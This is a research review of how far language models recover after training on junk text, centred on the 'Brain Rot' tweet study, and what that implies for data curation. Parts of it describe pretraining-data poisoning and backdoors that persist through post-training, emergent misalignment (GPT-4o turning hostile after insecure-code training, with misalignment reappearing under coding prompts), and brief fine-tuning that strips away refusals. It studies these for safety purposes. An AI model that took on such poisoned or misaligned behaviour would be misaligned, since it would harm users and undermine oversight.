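# How far language models recover after training on low-quality data, and what that implies for data curation

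## Training stages, low-quality data and how recovery is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Training on poor text can weaken its ability to reason, find information in long documents and refuse harmful requests, and later training on better text has so far only partly restored these abilities. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found such damage in four models that they had trained further on junk tweets. They tried to restore one of these models, and it recovered only partly.

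Data curation means choosing, removing, reweighting or rewriting text before a model is trained on it. This takes work and may discard useful text. Developers can be a little less careful at this stage if they can easily and completely repair the harm from low-quality data later, but otherwise they need to get the data right before training begins.

### From raw text to a finished assistant

Developers train a model in stages, and the first, pretraining, is by far the largest. They start with a network whose parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) are random, and feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of predictions, the network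 has learned grammar, facts and much of its eventual reasoning ability. It is now a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer requests.

The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which gives an example of how much data each stage uses. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model on 5.93 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of mid-training and 50 billion tokens that included many long documents, so that the model could handle longer inputs. Mid-training keeps the next-token task but uses a smaller, higher-quality dataset with a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places it in a "computational middle ground" between pretraining and what comes after. The boundary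 between pretraining and mid-training is not sharp. For example, 60% of the data in the second phase of Zamba-v1, a model in the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), was more of the pretraining data.

Continual pretraining takes a model that has already been trained and trains it on new text with the same next-token task. The process is almost the same as mid-training, but the timing and purpose differ. Developers use continual pretraining to update a model or teach it a specialised field, and there is so much new internet text that careful selection becomes difficult. Xing and colleagues trained their models on tweets at this stage.

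Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Preference training comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

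The datasets for these steps look tiny beside the earlier figures. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,152,112 examples in Olmo 3's instruction set for direct answers and 259,922 pairs in its preference set. Examples are hard to compare with tokens, but *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the size of every stage in tokens for Olmo 3 and for SmolLM3, another openly documented model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) adds a third case, a 16-billion-parameter model that the chip maker AMD trained on its own hardware.

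| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 8 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training and long documents | 150 billion tokens | 3.2 trillion tokens | about 314 billion tokens |
| Post-training | 45 billion tokens | 37.5 billion tokens | about 2.9 million instruction examples, 150,000 preference pairs, 29,800 reinforcement-learning prompts |

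For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. The prompt count for Instella-MoE understates the amount of post-training, because its main reinforcement-learning run generated 512 answers in each of 1,400 steps, or roughly 717,000 answers from fewer than 30,000 prompts. Time is in some ways a fairer measure, and it shows a smaller gap between pretraining and post-training. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on all the pretraining stages of their 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 days on post-training, including several trial runs to find good settings.

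A small repair might work because the damaged model still has most of its abilities, whereas pretraining starts from random weights. If the harm lies mainly in how the model answers, a modest amount of instruction tuning might fix it, since instruction tuning shapes how a model answers. The harm may also have come from very little text. Xing and colleagues used about 1.2 million tokens of junk tweets, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. Their largest instruction-tuning repair contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but its 50,000 examples were only about one forty-third of the number in Olmo 3's instruction set. The repair was therefore large relative to the damage but small relative to ordinary post-training, so describing it as "a lot of clean data" is ambiguous.

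The term "full post-training" in a research paper needs similar caution. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it, follows the Olmo 3 recipe with 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs. That is close to industrial practice for an openly documented model of this kind, but it leaves out reinforcement learning.

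### What counts as low-quality text

Researchers use "low-quality" for several things that have little in common except that someone would rather not train on them.

The most common kind of low-quality data is uninformative text. Web pages are full of menus, fragments and repetition. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out documents that were very short, had few letters and digits or repeated themselves, and removed stock phrases such as "items in cart". These filters, and one that kept only English, cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. Sensational text, such as clickbait, exaggerated claims and posts written to catch attention, is similar. It can be grammatical and varied but still contain very little information. The junk tweets are an example.

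Toxic text, which insults or threatens, may by contrast be as informative as polite text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested this by adding material from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse, to the pretraining data of a set of models. With the total number of tokens held constant, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 31.2% with no toxic text and 32.8% with 20% toxic text. These results show no sign of harm to general ability, but they are not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so scores had limited room to fall.

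Models trained over successive rounds on text generated by other models may forget the rarer parts of human language, an effect called model collapse. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) treats this as a separate research direction from work on noisy or badly written pages. Machine-generated text is not necessarily bad, and developers add it on purpose. For example, the Instella-MoE team included synthetic mathematics problems in the data they used to restore lost skills.

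An attacker writes planted text to teach a future model a particular harmful behaviour, and the text may look harmless enough to pass a quality filter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can get such text into web-scale training data through public discussion interfaces on third-party websites. Average scores on general benchmarks measure this harm poorly, because the attacker may want the model to behave normally nearly everywhere.

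Findings about one kind of low-quality data need not hold for another, and even findings about what looks like the same kind can seem to conflict. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained small GPT-2-type models (124 million parameters) with growing amounts of incorrect text, and their ability to predict clean text got only slightly worse. Yet *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which low-quality data reduced the amount of knowledge a model could store, sometimes by a factor of up to 20. Both results can be right, because the GPT-2 comparison added incorrect text without removing clean text, and predicting clean text is a different test from recalling facts.

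The 4chan result is therefore not evidence that junk tweets are harmless, nor is the tweet result evidence that toxic text destroys reasoning. The experiments also differ in timing, since the 4chan and GPT-2 experiments mixed bad text into training from the start, while the tweet experiment used models that had already finished their original training.

### Baseline, control model and recovered fraction

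To say how far a model has recovered, one needs something to compare it with. There are two usual choices.

The baseline is the model as it was before the harmful training. Xing and colleagues gave their damaged models a round of instruction tuning after training them on the tweets. Instruction tuning changes scores by itself, so they gave the baseline the same tuning. Otherwise, part of the difference in scores might have come from the tuning examples rather than the tweets.

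The control model is a copy trained by the same procedure on the same number of tokens, but with non-junk text. It is needed because any further training can disturb a finished model. This is clearest in safety, where even harmless new data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

The residual gap is the difference between the repaired model's score and the chosen reference. The recovered fraction puts the repair in proportion to the loss:

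recovered fraction = (repaired − damaged) / (reference − damaged)

The measured recovery depends on the reference score. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test, harmful training lowers its score to 60, and a repair raises it to 70. Against the baseline of 80, the recovered fraction is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or one half, and the residual gap is 10 points. If a control model scores 75, the recovered fraction for the same repaired model is (70 − 60) / (75 − 60), or two thirds, against the control, and the gap is 5 points.

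Comparing the repaired model with the baseline shows whether it has regained its original performance. Comparing it with the control shows whether it has recovered from the harm caused specifically by the junk data. In the example, 5 of the 20 lost points are also lost when the new text is decent, so they are due to the further training itself and only the other 15 are due to the junk. A repaired model that reached 75 would have recovered those 15 points but would still be worse than the original model.

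The share of the damage attributed to junk data depends on the control used. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, with the model prompted to reason step by step, the tweet study's Llama 3 8B baseline scored 77.2 and the version trained only on short, popular tweets scored 57.2. The control, trained on long tweets that nobody had liked or shared, scored 72.1. Xing and colleagues also tried general web text as a control, which gave 66.6, and randomly chosen tweets, which gave 66.8. The junk accounts for 14.9 of the 20 lost points when compared with the long tweets, and for between 9 and 10 when compared with either of the other controls.

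A control model can score above the baseline. Qwen3 4B scored 68.1 on the easier ARC questions before training on any tweets, 75.0 after training on the control tweets and 51.7 after training on the popular ones. A repair that brought the score back to 68.1 would be a full recovery measured against the baseline, but only a 70% recovery measured against the control.

The fraction recovered is unstable when the original drop in score is small. On RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs, the same Qwen model fell only from 95.0 to 93.3, so one point of measurement noise would look like a 59% recovery. The fraction can also exceed 100% if the repair teaches the model something new. If the repair would improve even an undamaged model, comparing the repaired model with an untreated control overstates the recovery. Putting the control through the same repair makes the comparison fairer.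 Xing and colleagues report the damage remaining after their repairs as absolute differences from the baseline, so readers who want the fraction have to calculate it from the scores.

Where a lower score is better, as with a measure of harmful answers, the formula still works, because both differences change sign.

### "Was not restored" and "cannot be restored"

Xing and colleagues write in their abstract that more instruction tuning and clean pretraining "cannot restore baseline capability", but in their conclusion they write that the damage persists after tuning "at the scales we tested". The conclusion's wording describes what they found, whereas the abstract's, if read as a general law, would also cover repairs that nobody has tried.

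A failed repair shows only that one dataset, in one amount, with one training method and one learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the parameters), did not restore the model. The claim that a model "cannot be restored" covers every combination of these, so a single success would refute it. Taken literally, the claim is almost never true, because a developer who kept a copy of the old parameters can load it, and one who didn't could in principle train again from scratch. A useful version of the claim needs a limit, such as "by no repair that takes less compute than retraining". Supporting it would require a different kind of evidence from a single failed repair, such as scores that stop rising as the amount of clean data increases, or very different repairs that all stall at the same level.

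Liu and colleagues saw this difference when training Instella-MoE, although the damage came from training on long documents, not low-quality text. During that training, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.1 to 62.8. They then compared four data mixtures for a recovery stage of about 20 billion tokens. A broad, general mixture raised the score to 64.5, a recovered fraction of 12%. If they had tested only that mixture, they could have concluded that clean data barely helps. A mixture with more mathematics reached 80.5, and one balanced across mathematics, code and reasoning reached 81.5, above the starting point. Part of that rise may reflect fresh practice rather than recovery, since the data included synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K. The recovery stage also lowered the average on RULER from 83.9 to 79.4, reversing some of the long-document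 skill gained in the previous stage.

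## Three views of what the remaining gap shows

After the best of the repairs, the junk-trained Llama 3 8B was still well short of its baseline. Xing and colleagues report remaining gaps of 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge with step-by-step reasoning, 9 points on RULER and 17.4 points on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions on which a higher score means a less safe model. It is easy to go straight from those gaps to the advice that developers must clean their data before training, but the argument needs five premises:

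1. Training on junk text causes a model to lose ability or become less safe.
2. The repairs that researchers have tried leave a gap.
3. The gap reflects the nature of the damage and not the weakness of the repairs.
4. What holds for a small continual-pretraining run also holds for pretraining at large.
5. Curating the data costs less than the loss it prevents.

If all five hold, developers should curate pretraining data rather than count on repairing the model later. The argument fails if any one of them is false. If junk did no harm, there would be nothing to prevent, and if the known repairs closed the gap, developers could clean up afterwards. If the repairs were simply weak, developers might do better to work on stronger ones. If a small run on tweets is a poor guide to pretraining, the advice applies only to developers who update finished models on text like this. If curation costs more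 than the harm, developers would do better to accept the harm. Even if the argument fails, curation may be worthwhile for reasons other than the gap left after repair, such as helping the model learn more from each token.

### What the tweet experiments tested

Xing and colleagues tested whether junk causes losses and whether certain repairs leave a gap. They did not test the other three premises.

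Their evidence of harm is good, though uneven. On ARC-Challenge with step-by-step reasoning, all four models scored lower after training on short, popular tweets than after training on the control tweets. The difference was 14.9 points for Llama 3 8B, 6.7 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 4.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B. Repetition in the junk does not explain this, because exact duplicates were less common in the junk tweets (5.1%) than in the control tweets (14.1%). Tweets that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, had rated as superficial or misleading did less harm. Llama scored 67.7 after training on those alone, against 76.6 for the matching control. It scored 77.6 when a fifth of the text came from the control set, so even very incomplete cleaning was enough to protect reasoning from that kind of junk.

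Xing and colleagues tried the repairs only on Llama 3 8B, which they found was the most sensitive of the four models. They prompted it to correct its own reasoning, gave it more instruction tuning, and trained it further on control tweets. They therefore have solid evidence that these repairs leave a gap in the worst-hit model, but none for the other three, which had less to recover.

They write that their study "does not aim to simulate from-scratch pre-training". In a web-scale corpus, other text dilutes the junk, whereas the data for an update may come largely from one source. They calculate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of The Pile, a public pretraining dataset, but that category is much broader than viral tweets. They also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the junk. It lost about 5 points on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, compared with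 5.9 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so size gave little protection. Because they compared the larger model only with its baseline, it is unclear how much of the loss was due to the junk and how much to further training of any kind.

The researchers also did not measure how much text curation would discard, but their description of the tweets gives a rough idea. Tweets with more than 500 likes, shares and replies contain only 2.9% of the tokens in their collection. Dropping those would remove little text, but it may also achieve little, because a random sample of tweets was enough to lower Llama's RULER score from 93.9 to 76.4. Keeping only tweets as long as those in the control set would discard 96% of the tokens, so a filter that works on this source may leave very little text.

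### The case that the change is internal and lasting

Xing and colleagues attribute the gap to "persistent representational drift", meaning that junk training changed how the model encodes information and not only the form of its answers. They first considered a simpler explanation. Most of the wrong answers contained no reasoning, so the junk might only have taught the model to give short, tweet-like answers. If so, having the model write out its reasoning should restore the lost ability.

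Researchers gave the model a list of faults in its answer and had it try again. When the model wrote the list itself, it skipped fewer steps but made more errors than it did without a list. Lists from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, helped, but they also supplied outside reasoning and facts. Instruction tuning recovered part of the loss, and further training on control tweets recovered less. The argument is that these different treatments should have worked better if the damage were only a matter of format.

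Lasting damage would also matter in practice because developers update the same model repeatedly. Each update would start from whatever damage the last one left, and Xing and colleagues warn of "cumulative harms". A developer who notices falling scores may not know which text caused them. The junk tweets had as varied a vocabulary as the control tweets, and a filter that sees only the words cannot check a tweet's popularity, which depends on how readers reacted. Xing and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data planted behaviour that outlasted post-training, so it is at least plausible that a small amount of text can have a lasting effect.

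Deriving a general rule about pretraining from this case requires accepting all five premises. Xing and colleagues claim less, limiting their findings to continual pretraining on tweets.

### The case that the damage is shallow

The opposite reading is that junk training changed what the model tends to do and left most of its abilities intact. The types of error offer some support for this. The junk-trained Llama got 501 of 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions wrong, and GPT-4o-mini classed 74.8% of those failures as answers with no reasoning and 11.8% as factual errors. The second figure may understate factual errors, because GPT-4o-mini looked for them only in answers that contained some reasoning. Still, answering immediately does not show that a model is unable to reason.

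Research on safety training supports the same view. Xing and colleagues cite studies in which a small set of good examples was enough to make a model follow human preferences, and others in which a little ordinary fine-tuning undid this. If the behaviour is that easy to remove, it may also be easy to restore. This argument applies better to refusals of harmful requests than to lost accuracy on science questions.

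The main reason for doubt is how the repairs were done. The instruction tuning stopped at 50,000 examples because that was all of Alpaca, the dataset Xing and colleagues used. The other repair used control tweets as its "clean" text, but these had lowered the score of an undamaged Llama, so more of them were unlikely to fully restore a damaged one. Xing and colleagues did not try preference training or reinforcement learning. The Instella-MoE developers, repairing a different kind of damage, found some data mixtures far more effective than others, so a poor result from one mixture is weak evidence about the rest.

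A person persuaded by this accepts that junk causes losses and that the repairs left a gap, but rejects the claim that the gap reflects the damage. It then matters less whether small runs are a guide to pretraining. Curation is also less valuable, because it would save a developer only the cost of a good repair. But that repair is hypothetical. Xing and colleagues call for "stronger mitigation methods", and developers can't rely on such a method until someone restores this model at a reasonable cost.

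### The case that some low-quality data is useful

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* makes this case for toxic text, arguing that a model pretrained on some of it forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which makes the finished model easier to steer away from toxic language. If so, filtering out all toxic text could produce a model that is harder to correct.

The tweet experiments support this position a little. People agreed with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of tweets as junk or high-quality only 76% of the time, so a filter built on those ratings would, by human standards, misjudge about one tweet in four. The effects of the junk were also mixed. Training on the tweets rated as junk raised Llama's agreeableness score on a personality questionnaire from 75.6 to 82.0, but it also raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 46.1.

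People who hold this position can accept everything Xing and colleagues measured. They reject a general rule drawn from it, because text that harms a finished model in a concentrated dose may be useful as a small part of pretraining, and removing it would then lose a benefit that the rule doesn't account for. They can still agree with Xing and colleagues about what to do in practice, since a developer could keep viral tweets out of an update and still leave some toxic text in the pretraining corpus.

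The table shows which premises a person would accept on each reading.

| Premise | The change is lasting | The damage is shallow | Some bad data is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk training causes losses | Yes | Yes | For some kinds of text |
| The repairs tried leave a gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gap reflects the damage, not weak repairs | Yes | No | Either way |
| Small runs are a guide to pretraining at large | Yes, for the general rule | Either way | No |
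| Curation costs less than the loss it prevents | Yes | Only if good repairs are expensive | Not for all text |

### How the authors narrowed their claims

Xing and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* In the revised version, they replaced the exclamation mark with a subtitle, *A Pilot Study on Twitter/X*, and made many of the claims more cautious.

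In the first abstract, Xing and colleagues said they would "causally isolate data quality" and concluded that data quality "is a causal driver" of declining ability. In the revised abstract, they write that "social effects of data could be a causal driver", and only "in continual pre-training". They had written that popular tweets "damage" reasoning and safety, but now write that such tweets are "associated with larger declines". They also say the findings are specific to Twitter data and the models they studied.

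They also became more careful about repair and curation. They had described the harm as "persistent against large-scale post-hoc tuning" and careful curation as "essential". In the revised conclusion, they limit the persistence to "the scales we tested" and call curation "one potential safeguard". The new wording fits the experiments much better, since the repairs were small compared with ordinary post-training.

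The revision is less thorough on whether the damage is deep. The abstract, which is the part most people read, still has the unqualified claim about repair, followed by the inference to representational drift. That inference has the least direct support of the paper's claims, because Xing and colleagues drew it from test scores without measuring the model's internal representations. They also leave open how junk data changes what the model learns.

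Xing and colleagues also changed the control group in the revision. This somewhat weakened the case that junk data harms reasoning and greatly strengthened the case that it harms safety. On ARC-Challenge with step-by-step reasoning, the control score fell from 74.9 to 72.1, which reduced the harm attributed to junk from 17.7 points to 14.9. On AdvBench, the control model's risk score fell from 77.6 to 68.0, which raised the harm attributed to junk from 11.2 points to 20.8.

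### Press accounts of permanent harm

Much of the press coverage appeared in October 2025 and described the first version, which lacked the more careful wording. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in the Fortune article *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text*, was fairly restrained about the damage. He wrote that the effects "appear to linger" and noted that the study had not yet passed peer review, though he also raised the prospect of a "full-blown safety crisis".

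Others went further. The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* called the damage "hard to reverse" in one place and warned of "permanent degradation" in another. Dataconomy's *Researchers warn that LLMs can get brain rot too* (2025) gave "not really" as its answer to whether the rot can be cured, and called the amount of repair data "massive". *Study* (2025), from the news digest Improve the News, presented opposing accounts of the story, one of which called the harm "a permanent cognitive scar that can't be fixed". The few repairs tested in the paper do not show that the damage is permanent.

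Junyuan Hong, one of the study's lead authors, encouraged the stronger reading to some extent. Knight (2025), in *AI models get brain rot too*, quotes him as saying that once brain rot sets in, "later clean training can't fully undo it". Hong was right about the training he and his colleagues had tried, but the quotation doesn't specify how much clean training he meant, or what kind.

Some of the coverage also questioned whether the result applies to commercial models. Tom's Guide's *AI becomes dumber when trained on viral internet content* has "there's no cure" in its headline, but the article says a brain-rotted ChatGPT is unlikely because developers of the largest models select their training data carefully. The opposing account in Improve the News likewise says that AI companies "already filter training data effectively". If that is true, the danger to those models is small because their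 developers already curate, which is a reason to continue.

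## Whether the damage is deep or the repairs were weak

A language model can score worse after a bad training run for three reasons, which can look the same on a test. Its parameters may no longer hold a fact or skill. They may still hold it, but ordinary questions no longer bring it out. Or the model may have picked up a habit, such as answering without reasoning, that stops it from using an ability it still has.

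The three kinds of loss should respond differently to repair, however. A model that has lost knowledge has to learn it again, which is slow, and it regains only what the repair data covers. If the model has only lost access to the knowledge, a short repair should bring back much more than the repair data contains, including facts that never appear in it. A few good examples, or even a better prompt, should correct a bad habit, though it may return in situations unlike those examples. The damage is deep to the extent that knowledge has been lost. One training run can cause all three kinds of loss, in different proportions on different tests.

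### Smaller updates did less harm

Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the tweets at three learning rates. They used the middle rate in their main experiments. The undamaged model scored 93.9 on RULER and 47.5 on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning.

| Learning rate | RULER, junk | RULER, control | ARC-Challenge, junk | ARC-Challenge, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11.6 | 40.3 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
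| 0.00001 | 71.0 | 89.7 | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| 0.000001 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 46.3 | 50.4 |

At the highest learning rate, the junk-trained model lost nearly all its skill with long documents and did about as well as guessing on the science questions. It lost only about 6 points on RULER at the lowest rate. Much of the harm at the highest rate came from the size of the updates rather than the junk, since the control model lost 53.6 points on RULER, compared with 82.3 for the junk-trained model.

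A low learning rate reduces the damage, but the model also learns less from the tweets. The training loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting its training text, began at 4.57, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 97 equally likely tokens. It fell to 3.03 at the lowest rate (about 21 tokens) and to 2.20 at the highest (about 9). A developer who updates a model on tweets presumably wants it to learn something from them, such as recent events or new slang, and the model would learn less of this at the lower rate. The trade-off still looks favourable, because the lowest rate achieved about 65% of the highest rate's fall in loss with less than a tenth of the damage to RULER scores. Some of the extra fall at the highest rate may also be memorisation, because the model went through the same tweets three times.

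Most of the harm came from the first pass through the junk, which lowered the RULER score to 72.3 at the main learning rate. Two more passes lowered it only to 71.0. Xing and colleagues suggest that small updates do less harm because they limit how far the model's internal representations drift. That may be right, but neither the speed nor the size of a drop shows whether the model has lost information, because sharp early drops also occur in experiments where the information demonstrably survived.

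### Forgetting that quickly reverses

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies so that they would know exactly which facts a model had learned. They pretrained a model from random weights on six facts about each of 100,000 people, such as birthday and employer. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

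To find out whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts in the second half couldn't recover them this way, because the first half doesn't contain them. Copies taken during the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and a copy taken at the end of training recovered to 96%. The new training had erased very few facts and made most of the rest inaccessible. The researchers call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task.

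The researchers saw the same thing with safety. Llama 2 7B Chat initially refused every harmful instruction in AdvBench. Training it on ten examples that gave it an absolutely obedient identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. The researchers then trained it on ten harmful instructions paired with refusals, and the score rose to about 99%. The original model had written those refusals, so the repair used an undamaged copy, although a person could easily have written ten refusals.

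These results make it more likely that the repairs on the tweet-trained model were weak, but they don't show that a strong repair would be easy. The biography repair used half of the original questions, in exactly the right format. Xing and colleagues chose general-purpose data not tailored to their tests, because they wanted to know whether the damage could be repaired broadly. They didn't try repairing the model with a small set of refusals.

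Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how a model can lose access to many facts at once without losing the facts. They began with a very small network that stores each fact as a link between a key (what the question is about) and a value (the answer). All the keys partly overlap, because questions of the same kind resemble each other:

key = √α × (shared part) + √(1 − α) × (part specific to the fact)

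Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. When the network learns new facts, each update also moves its internal representations of old facts, because of the overlap. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the updates push in the same direction, and every old representation moves that way at a speed proportional to α:

movement of an old representation = −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

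The old facts shift together, so they remain as distinct from each other as before, but the shift favours the new answers so strongly that the network gives those instead. Each old fact also drifts a little in its own direction. This drift is slower, but it builds up over time and is what actually erases facts.

The researchers then tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model, by training it on new facts and tracking old ones that it had answered correctly. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, then partly returned without any further training on the old facts. It never returned when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the type of product hinting at the manufacturer, which kept the shared shift useful, so training never reversed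 it. In both cases, they could restore most of the old facts with arithmetic on the weights alone. They computed how training had changed each weight matrix, found the single direction that accounted for most of the change, and subtracted it. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Tweets have a lot in common, so training on them may cause a similar shared shift. Their style would keep helping the model predict more tweets, so the shift would probably not go away by itself. If this happened to Llama, "representational drift" would accurately describe the change, but the damage would not be deep, since a large drift can be easy to subtract. Xing and colleagues did not try subtracting it. The evidence from OLMo 2 is also limited to one small model and to recall of facts, which is simpler than reasoning.

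The best evidence about the tweet-trained Llama itself is mixed. Xing and colleagues tested it before and after the routine instruction tuning that followed the tweets, which used 5,000 examples. On RULER, this tuning raised the score from 29.6 to 71.8 and narrowed the gap with the control model from 51 points to 19. Such a small set of general examples could hardly have retaught the skill, so much of the loss must have come from reduced access to it or from changed habits. On ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, the score rose only from 36.6 to 40.9, and the gap grew from 5.2 points to 7.1. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that the junk harmed the model's reasoning itself. This is some of their best evidence for deep damage, but it comes from one small round of tuning, and the gap would also have grown if those examples simply restored the control model's lost access more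 easily.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, GPT-4o became hostile in unrelated conversations after researchers trained it to write insecure code. Emergent misalignment is a good test of how easily harmful behavior can be undone.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on good data and tested it on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious behaviour. Only 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, removed the misalignment apart from one ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the misalignment score to 0.5%.

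They also looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many individual features. One feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. It seems that the insecure code mainly strengthened a character that GPT-4o had learned to imitate in pretraining. A few good examples could then weaken that character without teaching the model anything new.

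The reversal was incomplete, as some bad behaviours on a broader set of tests were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, so unrelated good data had suppressed the general hostility better than the habit of writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues say their results apply only to this type of misalignment and do not imply that light fine-tuning can fix all bad behaviour.

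Later work supports the quick reversal but questions how complete it is. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 sets of misaligning data against 12 sets of good data on Qwen2.5 14B. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, regardless of how the good data related to the bad, and results for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B were similar. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such a repair can look more complete than it is. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when a system prompt about coding made the context resemble the original bad data.

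*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises the possibility that the speed of repair is partly an artefact. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to erase the misalignment. The researchers then evened out a surface difference in the training data while keeping its meaning, and the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Their internal representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether behaviour was getting better or worse, which is another reason not to treat internal drift as a measure of lasting damage.

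A lower learning rate also worked better against emergent misalignment than it did for the tweets. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the intended task. Models usually mastered that task before they became misaligned, so the researchers could also stop training early. That wouldn't work with the tweets, because the short, attention-seeking style that seems to cause the harm is much of what the model learns. Emergent misalignment may also be less common than the GPT-4o results suggest, as it appeared consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models tested.

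Together, these studies suggest that a targeted repair could restore much of the tweet-trained model's lost safety, although a developer would have to test the repaired model with tweet-like prompts as well as standard ones. They provide much less evidence about its reasoning, because a wrong answer to a science question may come from a missing fact or a failed reasoning step.

### Why elasticity points both ways

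Other research examines which stage of training a model tends to fall back on. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a tuned model elastic if a much smaller amount of further training can nearly restore its state before tuning. They report that tuned models resist moving away from the behaviour they learned in pretraining and quickly return to it when disturbed.

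Their explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it does best overall if it favours its largest dataset. Suppose a model has learned from a large dataset and a small one, and a little data of a third kind then disturbs it. Ji and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the model's fit to both datasets gets worse, and that its fit to the small one gets worse faster by a factor of about

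k = (size of the large dataset) / (size of the small dataset)

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the weaker spring stretches further. Here, a dataset's size is the stiffness of its spring:

change in fit to a dataset ∝ force / size of the dataset

Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, so k is about 130. A small disturbance should therefore harm what the model learned in post-training about 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. This could explain why a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its grammar and general knowledge almost unchanged.

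The theory suggests that damage from a small amount of junk data should be easy to repair. Olmo 3's pretraining data is about five million times larger than the 1.2 million tokens of tweets, so the tweets' effect should be by far the least resistant to further training. Almost any later training on other text should undo that effect long before harming anything else the model has learned.

A flaw from pretraining would be much harder to remove. If just 1% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's taught some bad behaviour, that would be about 59 billion tokens, more than all of the post-training data. Post-training could still suppress the behaviour, but because it used less data, the next update would tend to weaken its effects first, and the behaviour could come back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises experiments by Ji and colleagues that are consistent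 with this. Training an aligned model back to its unaligned state consistently gave a lower training loss than aligning it had, and larger models lost their alignment faster at first.

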